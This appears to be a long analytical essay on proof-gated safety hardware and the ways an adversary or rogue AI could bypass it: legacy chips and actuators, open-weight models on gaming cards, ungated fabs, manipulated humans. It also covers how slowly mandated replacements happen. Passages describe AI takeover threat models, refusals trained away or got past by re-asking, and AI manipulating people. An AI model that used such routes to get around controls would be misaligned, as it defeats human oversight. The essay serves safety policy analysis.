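# Ways around proof-gated safety hardware: old devices, new chip production and human intermediaries

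## What proof-gated enforcement is and where the objection starts

Proof-gated enforcement is a proposed way of controlling dangerous machines. A DNA synthesizer, a drone or a rack of AI chips would act only after secure hardware inside it had verified a mathematical proof that the action satisfies a written safety rule. The proposal comes from AI safety research, where researchers worry that a very capable AI, or a person using one, could outwit any safeguard that relies on human judgment. *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by the physicist Tegmark and the computer scientist Omohundro, is the best-known statement of the proposal. It argues that proof is the strongest tool people have against such an adversary, because a false theorem can't be proved, however intelligent the adversary is.

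A natural objection is that the adversary can use a machine without the proof-checking hardware, so it doesn't need to defeat the proof or the hardware. How serious this objection is depends mostly on facts about old equipment, chip factories, governments and people, but its logic depends on how the mechanism works.

### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A formal specification states what a system must or must not do, in mathematical language precise enough that every possible behavior either satisfies it or doesn't. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to write a specification that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. "Don't harm humans" is much harder to specify, and nobody has a satisfactory version.

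A machine-checkable proof is a chain of small steps from agreed axioms to the claim that a particular program or action meets the specification. It spells out every step, so a computer can confirm that each one follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. The program that does this, called a proof checker, can be very simple. Metamath, a system for writing proofs in essentially any branch of mainstream mathematics, has a checker of only 300 lines of Python, whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

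Finding a proof takes much more computation than checking it. Similarly, finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 83 and 97 do takes one line of arithmetic. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that good guesses about intermediate goals greatly reduce the search. If a proof of length 2n requires a search through 2²ⁿ candidates, searching for two halves separately requires 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about two million candidates instead of about a trillion. In 2023 they could only hope that AI would soon do this at scale. AI provers have improved so much since then that the supply of proofs now looks like one of the less doubtful parts of the plan.

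Because of the asymmetry, people can rely on a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Even if a hostile AI wrote the proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms as long as the steps check out. The people relying on it need to understand only the specification and a few hundred lines of checker code.

### One gated action, step by step

In an invented example, simpler than any real case would be, a delivery drone carries a secure chip with one rule, that the drone must stay out of an eight-sided zone around a stadium. The control software, which may be an AI that nobody trusts, submits a flight plan made of straight legs as its request, along with a proof. For each leg, the proof supplies a straight line on the map that is supposed to have the leg on one side and the zone on the other.

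The checker then tests ten points per leg: the two ends of the leg and the eight corners of the zone. If both ends are on one side of the line and all the corners are on the other, the whole leg and the whole zone are on opposite sides, so the leg misses the zone. The checker also confirms that the legs join up and that the first one starts where the drone is. The chip releases power to the motors if every test succeeds and otherwise keeps them off. Working out a good route across a city might take a lot of computing, but the chip needs only ten thousand easy comparisons to check a plan with a thousand legs.

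The motors here are the actuator, meaning a device that changes the physical world. The chip, with its rule and its checker, is the gate, and the drone is a gated device. An ordinary drone, whose motors run on any command its controller sends, is ungated. The proof holds only if the drone follows its plan, so a real rule would need a safety margin and some model of the wind.

Tegmark and Omohundro use four terms for the parts. *Proof-carrying code*, an idea they trace to the computer scientist George Necula's 1998 thesis, is software that carries a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before it allows an action. They describe it as extending the blockchain "smart contract" from digital transactions to drones, robots, chips and chemical synthesis. *Provably compliant hardware*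 is any physical device governed by a provable contract, such as a lock that opens only to the correct key, an aircraft that will not fly into buildings, or a GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI) that runs only proof-carrying code. A *provable meta-contract* is secure hardware that controls how people create and change other contracts, for instance by requiring a vote before anyone can redraw the drone's forbidden zone. The word "contract" may mislead a little, since the device complies because it is physically unable to do otherwise, not because a court enforces the terms.

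The scheme belongs to a family that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines by three components: a world model that describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification. The certificate holds only relative to the world model.

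### An attack with a gate at every stage

Tegmark and Omohundro use a bioterrorism scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, to show what gates could do. In the scenario, a terrorist group uses an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas, to design a deadly virus and plan its manufacture. The group hires a laboratory to synthesize the DNA and assemble the virus, disperses it over a city with AI-controlled drones, and then spreads its message through social media bots.

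They write that provably safe infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage. The design AI would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. Data center GPUs would run only certified programs, and chip plants would not sell GPUs without built-in safety checks. DNA synthesizers and drones would not operate without proofs of safety, and the bots would fail a test of humanness.

Now suppose that one ungated machine exists at some stage. The consequences differ a good deal.

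The design AI is software, which is easy to copy. One ungated copy can serve any number of attackers, and anyone can send a finished design as a file. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves recall that when Meta gave academics access to a language model, its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaked within a week. A gate on the design AI therefore gives little protection without the gate in the chips, which would block an uncertified copy from running.

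A single ungated GPU leaves a fairly small gap in data center enforcement, because the largest models need many chips at once. An ungated chip plant is worse because, although it harms nobody directly, it keeps producing ungated chips and over the years can defeat the data center gate entirely.

A single ungated device probably matters most if it is a DNA synthesizer. A virus copies itself, so the attackers need only one successful order. In the scenario they hire a laboratory, so an ungated synthesizer in any laboratory would do. One ungated drone may also be enough, but even a perfect gate on every drone in the world would remove only one means of dispersal.

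The gates stand in series, which favors the proposal because attackers must get past every one. If they had an even chance of finding an ungated machine at each of the five stages up to the drone, and the chances were independent, they would succeed about one time in 32. But the chances are hardly independent. Anyone with enough ungated chips has got past the chip plant, the data center and the design AI at once, which reduces the five hurdles to three and raises the chance of success to one in eight. A laboratory or country that ignores one of the rules may well ignore the others too.

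### The objection in premises

The argument behind all this is short.

1. A proof constrains only the device that checks it.
2. For many harmful ends, ungated means already exist, or someone can make them.
3. A capable adversary will look for those means.
4. Therefore the guarantee covers what gated devices do, and does not cover outcomes.

The proponents can hardly reject premise 1, which follows from their own definition of a provable contract. Premise 3 is close to their starting point. They ask designers to adopt a "security mindset", repeat a lock-picker's maxim that security is only as good as its weakest link, and argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find any flaw that exists. The dispute is therefore over premise 2, an empirical claim. It is trivially true today, because no such regime exists and nearly everything is ungated. The objection's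 strength depends on how true premise 2 would remain ten or twenty years after a mandate, and for which machines.

The conclusion matters because proponents have sometimes promised outcomes. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk given that December, Tegmark (2023) spoke of "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics", and a designer pandemic was one of his examples. The paper supports a narrower claim, that malicious users cannot make openly released AI violate the specifications of "the hardware it must run on". This claim depends heavily on the word "must", because an AI has to run on gated hardware only if no other hardware will run it.

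Tegmark and Omohundro are aware of this. They call for global industry standards and a mandate on every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware, starting with the most dangerous facilities, and they note that anyone can now run open models on whatever machines they can get. Dalrymple and colleagues state that solving the technical problems is not enough unless the world implements the solutions. Their definition of guaranteed safety also requires the world model to cover every potential future effect of the AI system and its environment that bears on the specification. On a strict reading, certifying that no engineered pandemic will occur would require a model that includes every ungated synthesizer on Earth and its owner's intentions. Nobody will have that model, so in practice the certificates will be about devices.

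In an online exchange with a critic, Omohundro accepted much of this, agreeing that the transition to provably safe replacements "may involve great hardship and loss of life" and that older systems would probably be vulnerable in the meantime. *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) makes a more modest case for the program. It acknowledges that replacing insecure hardware is a much larger project than replacing software, and argues that each expansion of the "formally safe zone" makes an AI takeover more difficult. The objection does not apply to that claim, which is only that takeover becomes harder. An early review on a personal blog, Bayesian Investor's *Provably Safe AI* (2023), gave the strategy roughly a 50% chance of significantly reducing AI risk if the world coordinated to require it, but saw no clear path to such coordination.

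### Bypass, breach and bad rules

Using an ungated machine is a bypass, meaning the adversary reaches the forbidden outcome without passing through a gate. Two other ways the scheme can fail are easy to confuse with a bypass.

A breach makes a gated device act without a valid proof. An attacker might tamper with the chip, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors that erase its cryptographic keys at the first sign of intrusion. Or an attacker might exploit physics that the designers' model left out. Omohundro's example is Rowhammer, in which an attacker repeatedly accesses certain memory cells to flip bits in neighboring ones. The attacker can use these flips to extract cryptographic keys, even though the design of the digital logic is correct.

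If the safety rule is wrong, the gate can work perfectly and still let harm through. Zac Hatfield-Dodds raised this problem for the DNA synthesizer in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Proving that a DNA sequence is safe for humans requires first defining "safe for humans" in terms of biology that nobody yet understands, which Hatfield-Dodds estimates would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". A sound rule fails in much the same way when the world model is mistaken, because the proof is valid but the world doesn't behave as the model predicts.

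Goldhaber and Omohundro propose, as a test project, a mechanical lock that is provably impossible to pick. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet, at up to ten to one, that nobody would attempt the project by the end of 2026 or that the attempt would fail, and another participant accepted. While they were settling what should count as picking, a commenter suggested excluding a robot arm that takes the master key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket and uses it. That exclusion is sensible for the bet, but even a lock that can't be picked wouldn't stop a burglar from stealing the key, or from using a window if there is one.

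Breaches and bad rules may be the harder engineering problems. The complaint about "safe for humans" looks very strong against the synthesizer as Tegmark and Omohundro first described it, though a narrower rule, such as a ban on listed pathogens, would answer much of that complaint. But neither a narrower rule nor a tamperproof chip would restrict a synthesizer that has no gate.

An adversary could get around the gates in several ways. The most obvious is to use a legacy device, made before the mandate and still working. New hardware can also arrive without a working gate if it is counterfeit, falsely labeled or smuggled. Ordinary chip factories, most of which run older processes, could supply controllers for ungated machines, and a determined group might try to build a small fabrication line in secret. Some states may never join the regime, and equipment inside their borders would not be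 subject to it. People can also open a valve, carry a package or sign an approval on someone else's behalf. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AGIs to manipulate humans through persuasion, bribery and blackmail, and they give this as a reason for putting dangerous actions under provable contracts. But anyone who can still do these things by hand could be manipulated in the same ways.

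## Unmodified devices already in use

On the day a mandate takes effect, nearly every machine in the world will still be ungated. Most of them are small. Manufacturers ship tens of billions of microcontrollers (the single-chip computers inside toys, thermostats and engine parts) each year. Roughly 20 billion devices other than phones and computers are online, alongside several billion smartphones and more than a billion personal computers. Industrial controllers, which run pumps, valves and production lines, are far fewer, but plants commonly keep them for 15 to 20 years and sometimes much longer.

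These totals are a poor measure of the danger because they include devices like toothbrushes and light bulbs. A few billion of those without gating would hardly weaken a regime meant to prevent engineered pandemics. The danger depends on how much AI people can run on ungated computers, and on how many machines that could hurt someone will act on a stranger's command. Computing and physical action need separate treatment because old computers and old valves let people get around the regime in different ways.

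### The stock of AI chips

AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large models, are probably the best-counted of the devices already in use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that by the end of 2025 chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 data-center chips, of which about 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so a chip 2.3 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s.

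Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI accelerators in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. A regulator who wanted to find most of the world's accelerators could therefore start by contacting these five companies. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

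The stock is also young. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth in newly sold computing power at about 2.5 times a year. If the total grows at that rate, chips sold before a mandate would make up 40% of all capacity after one year and 16% after two. This dilution helps against an adversary who has to keep up with the frontier, but not if some fixed amount of computing is enough to do serious damage, because the old chips still work as well as before.

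Fixed amounts of that kind look small compared with the existing stock of chips. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, a leading model that xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so about 145,000 of them could finish in 100 days. That is less than 1% of what companies had bought by the end of 2025. But those H100s would draw about 100 megawatts, and the rest of the data center would roughly double that. Legacy accelerators could train a dangerous model, but hardly in secret or without the consent of an owner whom the authorities already know.

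### What runs on a gaming card

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one, and anyone can download an open-weight model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The true lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

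Scores from 2026 fit this fairly well. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, a 35-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in February 2026 scored 145, the same as Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's flagship of August 2025. Compressing a model of that size to four bits per parameter reduces its quality somewhat, but it then takes up 17.5 gigabytes and fits in the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory. But OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025, scored 147, so the gap to the frontier was at least ten months. The scores have error bars of several points, so a difference of one or two means little.

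The best open-weight models are closer to the frontier and much too big for one card. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* (scaling01, 2026) puts Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, the parameters would fill the memory of about 44 RTX 5090s. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that many cards, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could.

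How far such models trail depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its index between January and May 2026, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure probably reflects real ability better, since developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. In the most favorable recent result, reported by the programmer Simon Willison, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

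Hacking ability matters more to the objection than a general score, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured it directly. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reports that GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. AISI also ran it on a simulated corporate network with no active defenders, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older, and a full-length attempt cost an estimated $46. In AISI's tests of 2025 models, the lag behind closed models was 6 to 10 months.

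CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged the same model significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be true because closed models improved a great deal in those few months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the model's successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking. A reasonable working estimate of the lag is half a year for the best open models and about a year for models that fit on a gaming card.

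Safeguards inside these models do little to prevent misuse. When another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused some of the hacking tasks, AISI asked again a few times. People with the weights can also train the refusals away, and AISI notes that they can run copies on private systems that nobody monitors. Once a model's weights are public, a later rule about new chips comes too late for that model, because companies and other buyers already own plenty of ungated hardware that can run it.

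### Whether chip rules would have to reach home computers

Home computers are much worse at training new models. During training, the machines must constantly exchange large updates, and a home internet connection is far slower than the links inside a data center. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post from July 2026, puts the largest successful training run over scattered machines at about 0.1% of frontier scale. Even that run used proper AI chips in different places.

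The post defends Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a year-by-year scenario, running to 2040, in which the United States makes only good choices about AI. Under Plan A, chip factories, large buyers and data centers would register with governments and submit to inspection. The chips would eventually carry a mechanism that either the United States or China could use to halt them. Critics called this a surveillance state and asked whether they would need a license for a laptop.

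Plan A argues that the rules can leave home computers alone, because it estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. A government might conceivably enlist that many, but not secretly. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, which at present growth would happen in the mid-2030s, Plan A would consider a cap-and-trade system or redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI.

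Someone could also buy gaming cards in bulk and put them in one building, which avoids the slow connections. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that data-center chips were about three times as fast as consumer cards at training large models in 2025 and will be about five times as fast by 2035. A stockpile of consumer cards would probably give China a fifth or less of the computing power that IAPS expects from Chinese-made AI chips. That is still enough to quickly replicate GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. A buyer on the scale of a state could therefore use gaming cards to train a model some years behind the leading ones.

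Commenters on the Astral Codex Ten post raised objections that the numbers don't fully resolve. One, who had built a home computer from cheap old server parts, pointed out that today's high-end chips will end up in homes as their prices fall. Several doubted that anyone can make a chip that handles graphics but not AI, since both consist largely of matrix multiplication. Another predicted that manufacturers would design chips just below any legal threshold, that these would become the cheapest way to train AI, and that regulators would then keep widening the rules. Others replied that AI chips already differ visibly in their specifications, and that a ban would work well enough if it made training ten times as expensive.

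The defenders have the better case on training for now. The need to gather an enormous number of cards is a barrier, though a factor of three or five in speed is not much of one. The prediction about thresholds is also plausible, and Plan A partly concedes it by planning for redesigned consumer chips.

Most of this argument is about training, but a criminal or a rogue AI may only need to run a model. To limit that, Plan A relies on restricting the supply of weights. After 2030 the United States and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models, though nobody would search for old ones. If open-weight models still trail the frontier by half a year then, ungated computers would have models about as good as the frontier of 2029 or 2030, and their owners could keep adapting them. What legacy computers can do would therefore depend much more on when releases stop than on when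 the chip mandate starts.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is more relaxed about this. It argues that the developers of closed models have about six months to warn everyone and prepare, and that governments will react strongly after the first modest disaster. It also makes the good point that people with open weights can use a model but can't improve it as a frontier lab could. But a government that bans open weights after a disaster can't recall the copies people already have, so waiting for a first disaster is a worse policy for open weights than for a product that a manufacturer can withdraw.

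### Machines that obey any well-formed command

A capable model on an ungated computer still needs a way to affect the world, and most existing machinery provides an easy one once a command reaches it. Many industrial controllers accept Modbus, a protocol from 1979. Over a modern network, a command to switch one output, such as a valve, is 12 bytes long. The bytes specify the device, the operation, the output and its new value, and no field identifies the sender or gives a reason. The controller checks that the format is right and that the output exists, then opens the valve. A gated controller would also require a proof that opening the valve at that moment satisfies the safety rule.

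Vehicles and laboratory equipment also generally act on commands without requiring proof that they are safe. In many cars, the brake, steering and engine units share a wire, and the messages on it carry a type and a value but don't identify the sender, so a compromised radio can imitate another unit unless something separates the two. A laboratory robot runs whatever script the operator loads, and an older DNA synthesizer makes whatever sequence someone types in.

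The adversary must first reach the machine. Internet-wide scans have found well over 100,000 industrial control devices that respond to outsiders, but this count is a poor measure of danger. Some of the devices are decoys set up by researchers, and many only control the heating in office buildings. The count also leaves out controllers that an intruder could reach through a company's office network, and those may well outnumber the exposed ones. Even if an attacker takes over a controller, that may not cause a disaster. In November 2023 hackers took over an exposed controller at a water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, but the staff switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing.

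### Gating actions instead of computers

In his 2025 essay *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro grants that people will run and modify whatever models they want as long as they have free access to untracked computers, and he notes that Meta's open Llama models alone have passed a billion downloads. But he argues that harm generally comes from what models do in the physical and social world, and seldom from running them, so he would put the checks where models act. Social media sites, email providers and software distributors could demand a provenance record, a tamper-proof history of where a model or piece of content came from. Drone and robot makers could block control by AIs that lack such a record. For stronger protection, he proposes a provable contract between the AI and whatever it acts on.

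This is a good reply in many cases. A design for a virus hurts nobody until someone makes the virus, so a gate on synthesis could stop an attack that began on an ungated laptop. Another practical advantage, which Omohundro doesn't discuss at length, is that many actions pass through a server that belongs to someone else. An old laptop can move money only through a bank, for example, and the bank can put a gate on its own server without modifying the laptop.

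This approach can fail against fraud. Suppose the bank requires the account holder to approve each transfer, and an AI with a cloned voice persuades a pensioner to approve one. The proof is valid, so the transfer goes through. A stricter rule would have to formally define when a customer has been deceived, which is about as hard as defining "safe for humans".

The platform that carried the call or message might have caught it earlier by asking for provenance. But the rule applies to AI-generated content, and a scammer can leave off the label and pose as a person. The platform then has to recognize AI content itself or demand proof of origin from everyone. People can't reliably recognize AI content. In a study listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, from December 2026, US adults correctly identified AI-generated images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, compared with 71%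 for early Midjourney models. As for proof of origin, Omohundro points to Sony cameras that cryptographically sign their pictures, but most cameras and phones now in use don't, so a platform that rejected unsigned pictures would reject most genuine ones.

Political persuasion is harder still, because the only actor at the final step is a person who has changed their mind. Omohundro accepts that nobody can police all content on the open internet, but expects provenance tracking to work on the part that uses it. Even there, provenance mainly helps a court decide whom to blame afterwards.

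Hacking needs no special actuator either. The harm happens inside the victim's own computer, which is usually old and ungated. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published these fixes but not yet shipped them to users. An attacker could run such a model on private hardware against browsers that people already have. Omohundro answers that AI will eventually write software with proofs that it has no such holes. That software would reach ordinary computers faster than new hardware could, but it would protect only the computers whose owners install it.

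Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos, summarized in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is some evidence against the more alarming predictions, but three months is a short time, and a survey of individuals would probably miss a few large attacks on companies or utilities.

Old actuators are the most obvious problem for the reply. Drone makers can build a check into the drones they have yet to sell, but those already sold will fly on any command. The Modbus valve and the older synthesizer will also act on any command unless somebody puts a gate in front of them. Gating actions therefore shifts the problem of old hardware from AI chips, most of which belong to five companies, to machines with millions of owners. Some of those machines will be in service for decades.

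## How long mandated replacements take

Old machines wear out, so a mandate on new ones would eventually cover almost all those in use. How long that takes depends mainly on how long owners keep their machines.

### The arithmetic of wearing out

Suppose that from a certain date every new machine of some kind must have a gate. Suppose also that the total number in use stays constant and that owners scrap old machines at a constant rate. If the mean life is L years, they scrap roughly 1/L of the remaining old machines each year, and the legacy share after t years is

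e^(−t/L).

Solving for t gives the time until the legacy share has fallen to f:

t = L ln(1/f).

If L is 15 years, about the shortest time that plants commonly keep an industrial controller, half the old machines are gone after about 10 years. The share still in use falls to 5% after 15 × ln 20, or about 45 years, and to 1% after 15 × ln 100, or about 69 years.

The legacy share falls faster if the number of machines in use grows. With 3% growth a year, it reaches 5% after 31 years instead of 45. But growth doesn't remove any old machines, so it doesn't help against an attacker who needs only one.

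A constant scrapping rate is a pessimistic assumption for most equipment, because old machines break down more often than new ones. At the other extreme, if every machine lasts exactly 15 years and ages are evenly spread, the legacy share falls in a straight line, to 5% after a little over 14 years and to zero after 15. Both cases have the same mean life, so the thirty-year difference in the time to reach 5% comes entirely from the minority of owners who keep a machine far longer than average.

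A compulsory retirement date changes the result more than anything else. After ten years of ordinary scrapping at L = 15, 51% of the old machines are still in use. If the law then bans them and 98% of the remaining owners obey, the legacy share drops to 1% at once, 59 years earlier than it would through ordinary scrapping alone. However, owners must scrap half the original stock while it still works.

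Buy-backs are weaker. A single purchase that removes 30% of the old machines brings every later milestone forward by 15 × ln(1/0.7) years, or just over five. A permanent bounty that doubled the scrapping rate would halve all the waiting times, to about 22 years until 5% of the old machines remain and 35 until 1% remain. Buy-backs also tend to bring in machines their owners hardly use, and somebody planning an attack won't sell.

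Even 1% of the roughly 20 billion connected devices is 200 million. If a rarer machine had 10,000 units in use and they were scrapped at a constant rate, 100 would remain after 69 years, and the last one would survive for about 147 years on average. Hardly any laboratory machine works for a century, so this calculation isn't a forecast, but one determined owner can keep a machine running well past its normal life.

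### Five real mandates

The US car fleet is the closest match to the model because US safety rules apply only to new cars. Since September 2011, every new light vehicle has needed electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) projects that stability control will be available on 95% of registered vehicles in 2034. Rear cameras became compulsory on new cars in May 2018, and the institute expects them to reach 95% in 2040. Each feature is therefore expected to take more than 20 years after its mandate to reach 95%, even though many cars already had it when the mandate began. The institute expects automatic emergency braking, which 20 carmakers voluntarily agreed to adopt by 2022, to reach 95% in 2045.

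These figures also roughly test the constant-rate assumption. The average US passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council, and in a steady stock with constant scrapping the average age equals the mean life. About 43% of registered vehicles had no rear camera in 2023. With L = 12.8, the fall from 43% to 5% would take about 27 years, but the Highway Loss Data Institute expects it to take 17, so cars disappear faster than the constant-rate formula implies. However, the institute warns that growth in the share of vehicles with a feature slows sharply after 95% and that no feature has yet reached 100%. Some may never reach it, partly because some people keep old cars as collectibles.

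Positive train control is a closer match to a gate because it stops a train automatically when the driver is about to pass a red signal or is going too fast. Accident investigators had recommended it since 1969. Congress required it in October 2008, a month after a commuter train in Los Angeles ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The law gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install it on major lines.

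GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015), a report by the congressional audit office, found that 20 of 29 railroads expected to finish installing the mandated system one to five years late. They needed more than 20 major components, many of them new inventions, and few suppliers made them. Each railroad's locomotives also had to work with the equipment on other railroads' tracks, and one large freight company had to arrange this with 260 tenants. The railroads expected these delays even though almost all of them were adding the system to existing equipment instead of replacing it (GAO 2013).

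In May 2015 a speeding Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia, killing eight people, on track where positive train control wasn't yet working. Congress still postponed the deadline that October, to 2018 with extensions to 2020. Metro Magazine reported that the railroads had warned they would probably have to close major corridors without an extension. Reyes (2018), in *Oversight of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States*, put the industry's costs above $14 billion, plus 15 to 20% of the capital cost every year for operation and maintenance. *Next Steps for Positive Train Control Implementation* (Federal Railroad Administration, 2019) reported that the system covered 87% of the required route miles by June 2019. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced completion on all 57,536 required miles in the last days of 2020, twelve years after Congress passed the law.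 The government had provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans. More than half of the national rail network was never subject to the requirement.

No law required chip payment cards in the United States. Visa announced its plan to move to chips in August 2011, and the other card networks followed. From October 2015, losses from counterfeit cards fell on whichever side, the bank or the shop, hadn't adopted chips. The Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2016) gives a projected cost of at least $6 billion for the change, and Digital Transactions' *EMV at 10* gives a later estimate of $10.5 billion. Stewart's *EMV Accounts for More Than Half of Major-Brand U.S. Cards* reports that 2% of in-person card payments used chips at the end of 2015 and 19% a year later. The share reached 53.5% in 2018, 63% in 2019 and 93.5% in 2024.

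Testing delayed many shops. Certifying a checkout system normally took three or four weeks, but took four to six months in the rush before the deadline. One New York supermarket chain spent about $700,000 to be ready on time but was still waiting for certification the following March. Fuel pumps took longest. The networks first set a date of October 2017 for pumps, then moved it to October 2020 because, as Visa explained, the pump equipment wasn't ready, and then to April 2021 because of the pandemic. Even then, Visa (2021) told fuel sellers that the date "is not a deadline" and that they could decide whether chips suited their business.

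A 1997 US law required television stations to end analog broadcasts by December 2006, but allowed exceptions where too few households were ready. In February 2006 a new law fixed the date at February 17, 2009, and offered each household two $40 coupons for converter boxes, which let old sets show digital broadcasts. Nobody sold a cheap converter at the time. *Outside the Box* (2010), by NTIA, the agency that ran the coupon program, reports that manufacturers had barely 12 months to bring one to market instead of the usual 18.

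Money for converter-box coupons ran out in January 2009. More than 4.2 million requests were still on the waiting list in mid-February (NTIA 2009), and Congress moved the switch to June 12. The share of completely unready households fell from 9.6% to 2.5% in the year before the switch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Transition to Digital Television*. The last full-power stations then ended analog service on schedule, leaving about 2.8 million households unprepared. Viewers eventually used 34.9 million coupons (KSL, *Digital TV converter box program complete*). Low-power stations, which the law exempted, could stay analog until 2021.

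Aircraft position broadcasting, known as ADS-B, is the only case where the regulator kept its original deadline. In May 2010, the US Federal Aviation Administration gave owners until January 1, 2020, to install equipment that continuously transmits an aircraft's position. Aircraft without it can't legally enter most busy airspace. Equipping a small plane typically cost a few thousand dollars, and the agency offered some owners a $500 rebate. However, it allowed operators with certain older satellite receivers to miss the accuracy standard until the end of 2024.

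| Change | Start | Original deadline | Outcome | Cost | Main reason for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear cameras in cars | Law of February 2008 | Regulation due February 2011 | On all new cars from May 2018; 95% of cars expected in 2040 | Roughly $45 to $140 per new car, by the regulator's estimate | Late regulation, then the long life of cars |
| Positive train control | Law of October 2008 | December 2015 | December 2020 | Over $14 billion | New components, few suppliers, shared tracks |
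| Chip cards | Visa's plan of August 2011 | October 2015 | 93.5% of in-person payments in 2024 | About $10.5 billion | Certification queues, fuel pumps |
| Digital television | Law of 1997, firm date set in 2006 | December 2006 | June 2009 for full-power stations | $2.15 billion in federal funding | Exceptions in the first law, then a shortage of coupons |
| ADS-B | Rule of May 2010 | January 2020 | On time, with some exemptions to 2024 | A few thousand dollars for a small plane | Older satellite receivers |

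### Why some went faster

A mandate can take longer to carry out with few owners than with many. Forty-one railroads took twelve years to comply, while tens of millions of households dealt with their televisions in a little over three once the date was firm. Few owners are easier to find and check on, but each has a lot of bargaining power, since no government wants to stop the trains. The five companies that hold most of the world's AI accelerators would be in a similar position.

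Cost per device probably mattered more. A converter box cost around $50 and the coupon covered most of it, whereas federal aid to the railroads was mostly loans and came to far less than the total cost.

What helped most, I think the record suggests, was that old equipment stopped being useful.

An analog television without a converter showed nothing after the stations switched, so the government didn't have to find the owners or persuade the last 2.5%. A plane without ADS-B loses access to most large airports. Chip cards spread more slowly partly because they still carried a magnetic stripe, which shops without a chip reader could keep swiping.

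Most of the machines that worry the proponents don't depend on anyone else in this way. An old valve controller or drone works just as well after a deadline. Regulators would have to restrict something it needs, such as a network connection, spare parts or, for a DNA synthesizer, chemicals. That would put pressure on ordinary owners, but an attacker could stock up beforehand. The ADS-B rule has the same limit, since a plane without the equipment can still fly and a smuggler can ignore the rule.

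### Replacing cryptography before someone breaks it

Much of today's encryption, and most digital signatures, depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. The move to post-quantum cryptography therefore needs to finish before anyone builds such a computer, and no government controls when that might happen. NIST, the US standards agency, began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first finished standards in August 2024. A 2022 White House memorandum set 2035 as the target for federal systems. In a November 2024 draft, NIST proposed to discourage the weaker of the old algorithms after 2030 and prohibit all the vulnerable ones after 2035. Britain's 2025 plan asks organizations to identify by 2028 what they must replace, finish the most important systems by 2031 and finish the rest by 2035.

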